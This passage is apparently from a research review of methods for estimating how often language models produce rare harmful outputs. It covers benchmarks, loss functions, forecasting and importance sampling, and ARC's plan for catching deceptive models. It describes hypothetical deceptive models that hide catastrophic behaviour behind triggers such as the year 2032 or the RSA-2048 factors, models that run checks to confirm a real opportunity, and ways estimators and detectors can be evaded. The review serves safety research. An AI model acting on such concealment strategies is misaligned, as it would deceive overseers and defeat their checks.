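The integral adds up the distance from the truth multiplied by the weight (t + ε)^(−α) at each point t between the truth and the estimate. The weight is largest near zero, and raising α makes it steeper, which increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero. A method's score is the average of P^(α−2) · B over the target tokens. The factor P^(α−2) makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether P is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, and an optional extra factor, P^(−γ), gives rarer tokens more influence on the average. Like the original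 loss, SPB is a proper scoring rule.

When ε is zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. At α = 1.5 the loss is symmetric, and an error by a factor of m in either direction costs

2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

A tenfold error therefore receives a penalty of 3.0 whether the estimate is too high or too low, whereas at α = 2 the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods in general, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where avoiding a miss may be worth many false alarms.

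The choice of ε determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which makes the penalty about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for one with probability 10⁻⁵. At α = 2, they used a smaller ε, and the penalties for the same two tokens are about 3,000 and 30 million.

### Splitting the rare event into commoner ones

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator, *Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (GA-AMLS). It adapts the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, which treats a rare event as a chain of more common ones. The original method makes small random changes to the inputs, which is difficult with text because tokens are discrete, so GA-AMLS changes the activations instead.

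1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations near the end of the network, and whiten them.
2. Model the whitened activations with a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, and treat the coordinates as independent.
3. Take 2,000 of the recorded activations and compute how far the target's logit is above or below its highest rival in each.
4. Keep the top 40 per cent, copy them until there are 2,000 again, and move each copy through 900 small random steps that tend towards typical activations, rejecting any step that would take it below that round's threshold.
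5. Repeat step 4 until the target ranks first, then multiply the surviving fractions, as in the original splitting method.

If 40 per cent survive each round, reaching an event with probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds. GA-AMLS never needs an input that triggers the target, and unlike QLD, it does not combine pieces of activations from different inputs.

It still assumes independence, because the distribution in step 2 has independent coordinates. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, and argue that an explicit distribution is at least easier to adjust or replace. The choice of distribution had a large effect in a small test on the *hex* distribution, with 12 target tokens and the two-layer model. With the t-distribution, GA-AMLS gave an estimate at least a thousand times too low for one token. With a normal distribution, it did so for 11 of the 12. With a version of the t-distribution in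 which coordinates tend to be extreme together, it did so for none.

Parulekar and Liu chose the t-distribution by tuning on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which a developer could measure with a modest number of samples. This avoids their own objection to the fit, but it assumes that the activations behave the same way much further into the tail.

GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no string of tokens would produce. Fitting the distribution to real activations makes this less likely, but Parulekar and Liu call the gap between activations and inputs a fundamental limitation of such methods, including QLD. Both methods learn from ordinary inputs what activations look like. If a dormant mechanism leaves no trace in those activations, neither method has a clear basis for estimating how often the mechanism will switch on.

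### What changed without the fit

These are the average SPB losses over the eight input distributions, with γ = 0:

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
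| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The search methods, MHIS and ITGIS, often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD tended to overestimate, and more so for rarer tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 targets, each method gave nearly the same estimate for a given token every time, so averaging several runs would do little to reduce the errors.

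GA-AMLS has the lowest loss at α = 1.5, although on the two-layer model it is nearly tied with QLD. The tie comes entirely from *hex*, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 and QLD has a loss of 66. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD averages 52.

At α = 2, where the loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, QLD ranks first because its errors are mostly overestimates. A few large errors still dominate its average. On *hex* with the two-layer model, its loss is about 14,600, while on four of the other distributions it is between 3 and 5. At this setting, a single estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁶ adds almost 12,000 to an average over 256 tokens, so QLD probably returned zero at least once.

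Besides removing the fit, Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had wrongly ruled out some activation vectors that produce the target. They report that this improved QLD's results, so the 2024 comparison had understated how well QLD could do. They do not say how much of the new gap comes from the bug fix.

The large losses of the search methods also depend on how the scoring treats a search that finds nothing. Wu and Hilton generously replaced each zero with a number chosen using the right answers. Parulekar and Liu scored it as a claim that the event is impossible, which is harsher than warranted, because finding nothing in 65,536 runs does not prove that. A developer could instead choose a floor in advance, such as 10⁻⁹, and report it whenever the search returns zero. For a token with probability 10⁻⁷, this would reduce the loss at α = 1.5 from about 334 to 16. Parulekar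 and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that GA-AMLS kept its lead at α = 1.5, but the search methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew. The order of QLD and GA-AMLS is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them and the search methods.

### The cost of the new leader

The original benchmark gave every method about the same number of model runs, but GA-AMLS uses much more computation. On the two-layer model, it took 408 seconds per target, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. It also needed about 800 times as many arithmetic operations as QLD.

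The reported operation counts allow a rough comparison between GA-AMLS and running the model more often. If the ITGIS count covers the standard 65,536 runs, one run of the two-layer model takes about 3.5 × 10⁸ operations. On that assumption, GA-AMLS uses as much arithmetic on one target as about 8 million ordinary runs. Random sampling with 8 million runs would help little with tokens whose probabilities are far below 10⁻⁶, so GA-AMLS can be worth using for a single rare token.

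For 256 targets, however, the same amount of computation would cover about 2 billion runs of random sampling, nearly half the brute-force sample that supplied the benchmark's correct answers. Each of those runs can be used to estimate all the tokens at once. GA-AMLS should compare better on larger models, since it recomputes only the end of the network, but on this benchmark it is an inefficient way to estimate many tokens.

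### Losing to a constant guess

Unlike Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu did not compare their methods with a constant guess, but the comparison can be calculated. Every target has a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a guess of 10⁻⁷ is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss on any token is at most 16.2 at α = 1.5. The lowest average loss in the table is 17.3, for GA-AMLS on the one-layer model, so the constant guess does better even in its worst case. Given how the one-layer targets are spread across the range, the guess would average about 4.6.

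A constant estimate also wins at α = 2. Answering 10⁻⁵ for every token would give a loss of about 4 on the one-layer model, compared with 7.9 for QLD. Wu and Hilton's best constant had a loss between 2.49 and 2.62, depending on the model, under a loss function that is nearly identical for estimates in this range.

The estimators still have some value, because the constant guess relies on knowing the range of the answers, which a developer would not know, and it cannot show which of two outputs is more likely. GA-AMLS's estimates mostly rise and fall with the true probabilities, but enough of them are wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands to ruin the average. With Wu and Hilton's fit, all the methods beat the best constant. The benchmark then measures how much an estimate reveals about a token's probability after calibration. Without the fit, it measures whether a developer could use the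 estimate directly, and on average none of these methods is accurate enough for that. ARC's plan to train a model until its estimated risk is acceptably small depends on such direct use.

### What brute-force answers leave out

Both versions of the benchmark take their correct answers from the same brute-force sample. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in that sample, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48 per cent. A token needs at least five hits to reach the lower limit of 10⁻⁹, so the rarest targets include some whose true probability is below the limit but which happened to appear more often than expected. As a result, the measured probabilities of the rarest targets will tend to be too high.

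This noise is much smaller than the methods' own errors, but it can change close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Its advantage was mostly on rarer tokens. On tokens with 50 to 200 hits, whose answers are fairly reliable, it beat QLD at all three model sizes, with losses of 16, 21 and 12 against QLD's 73, 51 and 45. On tokens with more than 2,000 hits, QLD was clearly better for the two- and four-layer models.

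The larger problem is that a token can be a target only if random sampling has already found several inputs that trigger it. This is because the benchmark's correct answers come entirely from running the model on concrete inputs, whereas the Alignment Research Center wants methods that do not rely on them. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the test inputs contain almost nothing that looks like 2032, billions of samples will probably never trigger the behaviour, and the benchmark would have no correct answer to score against.

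This favours search, because there is always something to find. But the advantage is limited, because a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs is still too rare to find by luck in 65,536 runs. The search needs some guidance from the model's gradients, and the frequent zeros show that it often lacks enough, even in small models where nothing is hidden. The need to measure answers by brute force limits how *rare* a trigger can be, but not how well hidden it is, so it does not explain why the benchmark lacks hidden triggers such as the 28-bit hash.

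Leaving out tokens that never appeared in the sample also hides false alarms. A method could give a probability of 10⁻⁷ to every token that the model practically never outputs, and its score would not change. This particularly helps methods that overestimate, as QLD does for rare tokens. It matters for safety because a developer needs low estimates for models that are safe. The existing data could be used to catch some of these false alarms. If a token never appeared in 2³² inputs, its probability is below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95 per cent confidence, so an estimate of 10⁻⁷ would be clearly wrong even though the exact probability is unknown.

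Accuracy within the benchmark's range is also weak evidence about rarer events. On the one-layer model at α = 1.5, QLD's loss rises from 14 for tokens with more than 2,000 hits to 139 for those with 5 to 20. The drop in probability between those groups is tiny compared with the drop from 10⁻⁹ to the 10⁻⁴⁰ in ARC's illustration. Parulekar and Liu make no claim about such events. They tested models of at most four layers, on independent tokens and single-token outputs, and say GA-AMLS's results are diagnostic evidence and cannot certify a model as safe.

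A win on this benchmark is therefore evidence that a method handles moderately rare outputs of small, ordinary transformers better than its rivals do, for a given penalty on underestimates and a given treatment of zeros. The method might still fail to detect a behaviour that sampling has never produced. Testing for that would require correct answers obtained without sampling. For example, a designer could build a network that outputs the target only when six chosen tokens appear in six chosen positions, and calculate the exact probability by multiplying the six tokens' chances. If each chance were one in 10,000, the probability would be 10⁻²⁴.

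## What do estimators of rare failures in large language models measure?

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the input is random but the model's answer to it is fixed. Large language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model may refuse the same request a thousand times and then comply once. For a query x, let p(x) be the probability that a sampled response shows the behaviour in question. If queries come from a distribution D, the overall failure rate is

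E_{x∼D}[p(x)].

Since 2025, several groups have used established statistical tools to estimate parts of this expression. Some estimate p(x) for one query at a time, while others forecast how large p(x) will get among many queries.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A test set of a thousand queries will probably miss a query that turns up once in a hundred thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approached this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each query's p(x) into a score,

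ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x)),

which rises as p(x) rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Under this rule, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 10 has p = 10⁻⁸, the worst in 100 has p = 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻². The exponent halves each time, so the forecast is 10⁻¹ for the worst in 10,000 and about 0.3 for the worst in 100,000.

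Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested forecasts of rare failures on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions. Most of the experiments counted only one particular harmful sentence as a failure, because its probability can be computed in a single run without sampling. This misses responses that give the same instructions in other words. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

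Across all the sizes tested, the forecasts of the worst query's probability were too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a normal curve fitted to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time, which matches Hilton's experience that the bulk of a distribution predicts its tail poorly.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of responses per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. The researchers also replaced the harmful queries with system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts worked there too, but Jones and colleagues cautioned that such answers might not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

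The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed the estimator's error and found that the estimator usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake. But it can predict too few if the test set misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of that kind. A test set of 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of including at least one, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86 per cent chance. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores may not reveal the problem.

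### Making rare responses common

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues held each query fixed and studied randomly sampled responses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models and used a separate judge model to classify the responses as harmful or harmless. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

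To avoid sampling so many responses, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to responses instead of inputs. They drew responses from a less safe version of the model and weighted the harmful ones to estimate how often the original would produce such responses. The estimate is unbiased if the less safe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. An even less safe version produces more harmful responses, but they may be less typical of the original, which makes the weights more uneven. They therefore chose the candidate version that they estimated would give the least noisy results.

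Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the brute-force sampling used 10,000 responses per query, and they excluded queries for which none of those responses was harmful. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of accuracy for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, and some of their estimates are that low, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹².

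Like the searches over inputs, this kind of estimate needs broad coverage. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same point about a related method. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used several estimators to measure how often a small model wrote toxic stories, then loosened the definition of toxic and reused the same samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3 to 58 per cent because its samples were concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

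Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It pauses partly written responses, groups similar ones, and writes more continuations for groups that few samples have reached, adjusting the samples' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. After the same change of definition, its errors were between 1 and 14 per cent, depending on how it grouped the responses.

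Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For three categories of harmful request, Angell and colleagues' method had errors of 31, 44 and 129 per cent, while the best version of Liu and colleagues' method had errors of 14, 16 and 26 per cent. This is weak evidence against the earlier method. In two of the categories, the less safe version of the model produced harmful responses *less* often than the original, so the rerun seems to have lost the advantage the method depends on. The harmful responses were also fairly common, with probabilities between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent. If each of the five runs used the full budget of 1,024 samples, naive sampling would have had standard errors of about 9, 7 and 28 per cent, so neither method clearly improved on it.

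An accurate estimate for one query can still poorly predict how a model will behave in deployment. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.19.

They then used the rewrites to forecast the risk on unseen queries. If a fraction f of test queries have p(x) above some threshold, the chance that n new queries include at least one above it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The forecasts were accurate when they used 30 per cent of the rewrites as the test set and the other 70 per cent to simulate deployment. But the split was random, so almost every request would have had rewrites in both parts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of familiar requests than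 for new kinds of request.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum study by Francisco Pernice of MIT and Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire, also used a less safe variant of the model under test, but fitted a trend instead of reweighting responses. Pernice and Aranguri mixed the two models' logits in varying proportions to make a series of models, from the less safe variant at α = 0 to the original, Qwen 3 4B, at α = 1. Once the rate of compliance with a harmful request dropped below half, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. If the rate is 10 per cent at α = 0.6, 1 per cent at 0.7 and 0.1 per cent at 0.8, for example, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.001 per cent for the original model.

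Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random request from the first group above a random one from the second. Their method matched the AUROC of naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer *rollouts*, or sampled responses.

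AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the requests, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The thirtyfold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests and does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. Each token from a mixed model requires running both models, so if they are the same size, the saving in computation is closer to fifteenfold.

The method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe variant. They did not tune it to reduce noise, a step Angell and colleagues had found important.

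### Searching among whole completions

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used methods that physicists use to simulate rare events, such as changes in a molecule's shape. In their main experiment, TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, generated 100-token continuations of one story opening. They counted continuations that were extremely probable or improbable, or that had an extreme readability score, which measures how old a reader must be to understand the text. They treated difficult prose as a mild example of unwanted behaviour, since the model was trained to write for children.

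The method starts with one continuation, cuts it short and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version using the same kind of rule as MHIS, set to favour extreme scores. Dorman and colleagues repeated this many times while gradually strengthening the bias towards extreme scores. They then used a standard technique from molecular simulation to combine the samples and remove the effect of that bias.

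With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the method measured events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. Doubling the length of the runs changed some tail estimates by almost 100%, so Dorman and colleagues claim only that these estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude.

Many of the most extreme texts were highly repetitive rather than just harder stories, and one repeated the same syllable more than 50 times, yet the model gave such texts a high probability. Among ordinary continuations, harder text tended to be slightly less probable, so anyone extending that pattern would have expected the extreme texts to be less probable too. The search revealed the change because it produced the actual texts. It could find them because readability varies by degrees, which gave it a direction to follow. Dorman and colleagues say that a researcher would need to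 construct a smoother substitute score for behaviours that are nearly always absent.

### What the estimates assume about unseen cases

| Study | What is random | Event counted | Saving over naive sampling | Assumption about unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries and responses | Harmful output or misaligned choice | Forecasts for 90,000 queries from 900 | New queries come from the same distribution, and the trend in the tail continues |
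| Angell and colleagues | Responses to a fixed query | Response that a judge marks as harmful | 10–20 times fewer samples | The less safe version shows the same kinds of harm, and the judge recognises them |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Responses to a fixed query | Compliance with a harmful request | Up to 30 times fewer responses to rank requests | The trend continues as far as the original model |
| Dorman and colleagues | Continuations of a fixed prompt | Extreme readability or probability | Much rarer events for the same number of tokens | The search reaches all the important kinds of extreme text |

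For someone evaluating a model before release, most of this work is more informative than the single-token benchmark because it deals with whole responses, and three of the four studies use natural-language requests and deployed models. The estimates can also guide practical decisions. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing red-team queries. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice, and 79 per cent of the time when the two options differed more than a hundredfold.

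However, each estimate depends on a choice of queries or responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the probability under a stated reference distribution before choosing an estimation method. A different distribution could give a very different probability for the same model.

All four methods also use more common behaviour that resembles rare failures as evidence about them, such as responses to less dangerous queries or the responses of a less safe variant. This is reasonable when a model fails by occasionally accepting a request that it usually refuses. But the resemblance may not hold for a model that conceals its conduct, because a variant that refuses less often may provide no evidence about a hidden plan unrelated to refusal.

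None of the four research groups claims to have solved this problem. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and did not study queries that change after testing or attackers who adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses. Pernice and Aranguri warn that their straight-line trend may not hold in other settings, and Dorman and colleagues describe their work as a practical starting point.

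## Would accurate estimates of rare outputs give worst-case assurance?

The estimators described so far are either inaccurate or rely on unseen failures resembling known ones. Even with an estimator that gave a model's exact failure rate on any input distribution, however low the rate, a developer would still have to choose the distribution, define a failure and decide what to do with the answer. In September 2024, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained how these steps might combine to protect against a deceptive model.

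### Xu's plan

Xu imagines an AI assistant that reads descriptions of engineering projects and suggests actions. It must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector returns 1 if a suggestion looks catastrophic. The developer could run the detector on every suggestion after release, but Xu assumes this would cost too much. Blocking a suggestion could also be dangerous in an emergency with no safe alternative. He therefore wants to remove the behaviour before release.

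He treats the red team as a source of random inputs. If the team's methods have a one in a trillion chance of producing an input that triggers a catastrophe, the team will almost certainly never find one. But an estimator could still give a failure rate of 10⁻¹² for the distribution those methods define. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to lower the estimate, while the red team looks for distributions that raise it. In the simplest version, the red team chooses the centre and spread of a normal distribution over inputs instead of a single input.

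The following month, the Alignment Research Center proposed a more ambitious "wide enough" distribution. It gives some weight to every possible deployment input, so any input on which a deceptive model would act badly adds to the estimate.

### From the test rate to the deployment rate

The size of that contribution depends on how the test distribution compares with real use. Xu gives no formula for this, but one is easy to derive. Let D(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution, and D′(x) its probability in deployment. Suppose that no input is more than c times likelier in deployment than in the test, so that D′(x) ≤ c · D(x) for every x. Adding this up over the set B of all inputs on which the model fails gives

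Σ_{x∈B} D′(x) ≤ c · Σ_{x∈B} D(x).

The left side is the deployment failure rate and the sum on the right is the test failure rate, so the deployment rate is at most c times the test rate. If c is a million and the developer can tolerate a deployment failure rate of one in a thousand, the test rate must be no higher than 10⁻³/10⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

The developer doesn't need to know which inputs are in B, and the bound holds even if an adversary designed the model with full knowledge of D. But the adversary can make the true rate as high as the bound allows by building a model that fails only on inputs that are a million times more likely in deployment than in testing. A deceptive model would tend to fail this way, because its behavior depends on signs that distinguish real use from a test.

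A developer can still check a test rate of 10⁻⁹ by brute force. If 3 billion random test inputs produce no failure, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹. However, one catastrophe in a thousand queries is far too many for a model that handles billions of queries a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion queries below one in a thousand, the developer needs a deployment rate of at most 10⁻¹², which requires a test rate of at most 10⁻¹⁸ if c is the same. Nobody could check that by sampling, so an accurate estimator would be valuable here.

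Accurate estimates would also help when c is 1, meaning that the test matches deployment exactly. Xu notes that a deceptive model could act badly at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to succeed eventually in deployment, which lasts much longer.

Keeping c as low as a million may be difficult, because an input has many details and their ratios multiply. If each of 20 independent details is twice as likely in deployment as in the test, the whole combination is 2²⁰, or about a million, times likelier. With 40 such details, c is about 10¹². The developer can exclude inputs that break the limit, but must then add their total deployment probability, η, to the bound:

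deployment rate ≤ c · (test rate) + η.

Showing that η is small requires separate evidence about the inputs the model will receive in use, because no estimate made on the test distribution can show it.

### Failures the detector misses

The bound applies to actual catastrophes, but the estimator counts only those the detector flags. ARC's default proposal for a detector is a trusted AI system that is weaker than the model it checks. The detector would have advantages over that model, since it could take more time, question the model about each part of a plan, run its own experiments, and flag anything it did not understand.

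Such a detector could miss most catastrophes and still be useful. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center post, an ARC researcher suggested that a one in a million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. If the detector catches every catastrophe with probability at least δ, the true failure rate is at most the flagged rate divided by δ, so

deployment rate ≤ c · (flagged test rate)/δ.

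If c is 10⁶, δ is 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance is 10⁻³, the flagged test rate must be at most 10⁻¹⁵. A weak detector is therefore acceptable only if the estimator can handle much smaller probabilities.

The catastrophe detector must also raise almost no false alarms. The Alignment Research Center points out that attackers can often fool image classifiers with altered pictures, and a catastrophe detector might misjudge some harmless actions in a similar way. An honest model that triggers the detector on one test input in a trillion can never meet the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, and it could look worse than a deceptive model that the detector hardly ever catches.

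The bound fails completely if the detector has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophe, because δ is then zero. A deceptive model could exploit this gap by causing only catastrophes of that kind, and a perfect estimator would correctly report that the detector never fires. ARC hopes to narrow such gaps with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag actions the model chose because they look harmless. Xu thought ARC was more likely to fail at estimation than at building the detector, so ARC had not given detectors priority.

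### Training against the estimate

Real estimators make errors, and training to lower an estimate can exploit them. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center post described a model that waits for an opportunity to act badly and runs N checks to confirm it is real. A real opportunity passes all the checks at once. An estimator that treats the checks as independent multiplies their probabilities and underestimates the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. If a real opportunity occurs in one input in 100, and each check passes only then, the true probability that the model acts badly is 10⁻², but with ten checks the estimate would be 10⁻²⁰.

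Each extra check would lower this estimate a hundredfold without making the model safer, so training against the estimate could favour models with more checks.

The reader also described the opposite error. A model might make up fake instructions for a biological weapon in a story but never give real ones. An estimator that cannot tell the two apart would overestimate the risk, and training the model to lower that estimate would remove harmless behaviour. The reader thought ordinary training showed that an algorithm could acquire the necessary understanding, but considered success unlikely. ARC's side agreed in its reply that it was "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped".

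A developer could keep a second estimator out of training and use it only for a final check. This would help if the two estimators made different errors, but estimators that both assume independence would probably make the same error here.

### Writing a distribution that contains the trigger

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised further objections in a series of posts that includes *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He mainly doubts that good estimates of rare behaviour are possible, but some of his objections would apply even to an estimator that analysed the model perfectly.

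One problem is that some correlations exist in the world but not in the model. Suppose an estimator shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correct probability depends on how people write prompts, which analysing the model may not reveal.

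The developer could avoid this uncertainty by defining the inputs as the output of a text generator that starts from random numbers. This would specify the distribution exactly, including all its correlations. ARC researchers considered this option in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, but did not find it especially compelling. The generator must learn from real data, so explaining why its output resembles real prompts raises the same problem. An exact answer about the generator's prompts would also apply to real prompts only to the extent that the two distributions matched.

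Matolcsi also doubts that a red team could write a suitable distribution. Hilton discussed this difficulty in *Low probability estimation*, using his example of the model that waits for 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough, because the model may detect other details that look wrong, such as an implausible president. Hilton suggested randomising the president's name and other uncertain details, in the hope that the model would treat some combination as real.

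If the red team randomises six details, each with ten equally likely options, the correct combination has a probability of one in a million. With 20 details, the probability is 10⁻²⁰. Each list of options must also include the correct one, and nobody can be sure that it does when the details concern the future.

Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine describing a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic. He argues that it is even harder to predict that a distribution will trigger bad behaviour when nobody can name a single input that would. Hilton's method is somewhat less demanding, because only a few samples need to be convincing, but it requires a larger c. Even a few convincing samples may become harder to produce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a study of 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations in its *Notes*, where it publishes early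 findings. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake.

### A trigger that nobody can produce

A deceptive model could also choose a trigger that no red team can write down. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, and then attempts a coup. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody is known to have found them, and doing so is beyond present computers. Matolcsi expects humanity to eventually have enough computing power to find them, and the model could then act.

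If each prime factor of RSA-2048 is 1,024 bits long, it is one of about 10³⁰⁵ primes of that length. A test distribution that inserted one of these primes at random would include a correct factor with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁵. If someone published the factors and one query in a million then contained them, such inputs would be about 10²⁹⁹ times more likely in deployment than in the test, and a c that large makes the bound useless in practice.

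A cleverer distribution could give the factors of RSA-2048 a higher probability than random primes do, but the difficulty of factoring limits how high. If people could sample from a distribution that gave the factors a probability of w, they would find them after about 1/w samples, because they can check each sample by division. So as long as factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, w must be so small that drawing 1/w samples is infeasible too.

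Such a small contribution would barely affect training. If every other source of risk together added only 10⁻²⁰ to the estimate, the RSA trigger would account for about one part in 10²⁸⁵ of the total. Matolcsi expects the signal to be lost in the noise, so training would not change the model's plan. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* said this was one of the objections that worried them most.

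In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton proposed a way around the sampling limit. A red team could specify a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", even if it couldn't produce any such inputs. An estimator that reasons about the model's structure might still be able to use that distribution. For RSA-2048, the condition would be that the input contains a correct factor, so the trigger would be certain to occur under the test distribution.

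The red team would still have to guess which condition to specify. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the condition could involve any cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve, or an obscure forecast about society. Xu accepts that widening the distribution will not detect every deceptive model.

### Knowing what the model knows

ARC replies that an estimator needs to capture only what the model has learned about its inputs. The estimator should use a link between untrue and unkind prompts if the model's weights encode one, but otherwise need not account for it. Similarly, a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 presumably encodes some probability that they will appear. If that probability is 10 per cent, an estimate that included it would be far higher than 10⁻³⁰⁵.

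Xu argues that this may be possible, using the example of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. Suppose the formula has 100 clauses, and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimated probability of catastrophic action of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate is reasonable if the formula is random, but could be far too low if training selected a formula that is easy to satisfy.

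In that case, training must have had access to information that made the selection possible. The Alignment Research Center hopes to run a parallel process that first assumes the model is random, then gradually takes in the information that training used. The trained model's existence shows that a process with a similar amount of compute can use this information, but not how to turn it into an estimate of risk.

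Matolcsi thinks it is reasonable not to require an estimator to account for correlations in prompts beyond what the model has learned. But he points out that an estimator held to this standard loses a practical use. The model probably hasn't learned how often users will provoke it into strange behaviour, so developers could not use the estimator to find out.

Matolcsi also questions what "knows" means. It might refer to probabilities that gradient descent has somehow built into the weights, but after more than a year at ARC he still could not explain this idea. Or it might refer to a probability that the model considers while planning, such as the chance that its coup signal will appear. Extracting that probability from a model that tries to hide it is essentially the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He adds that the relevant information is in the particular instance where the model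 makes its plan, so analysing a distribution of inputs may not help.

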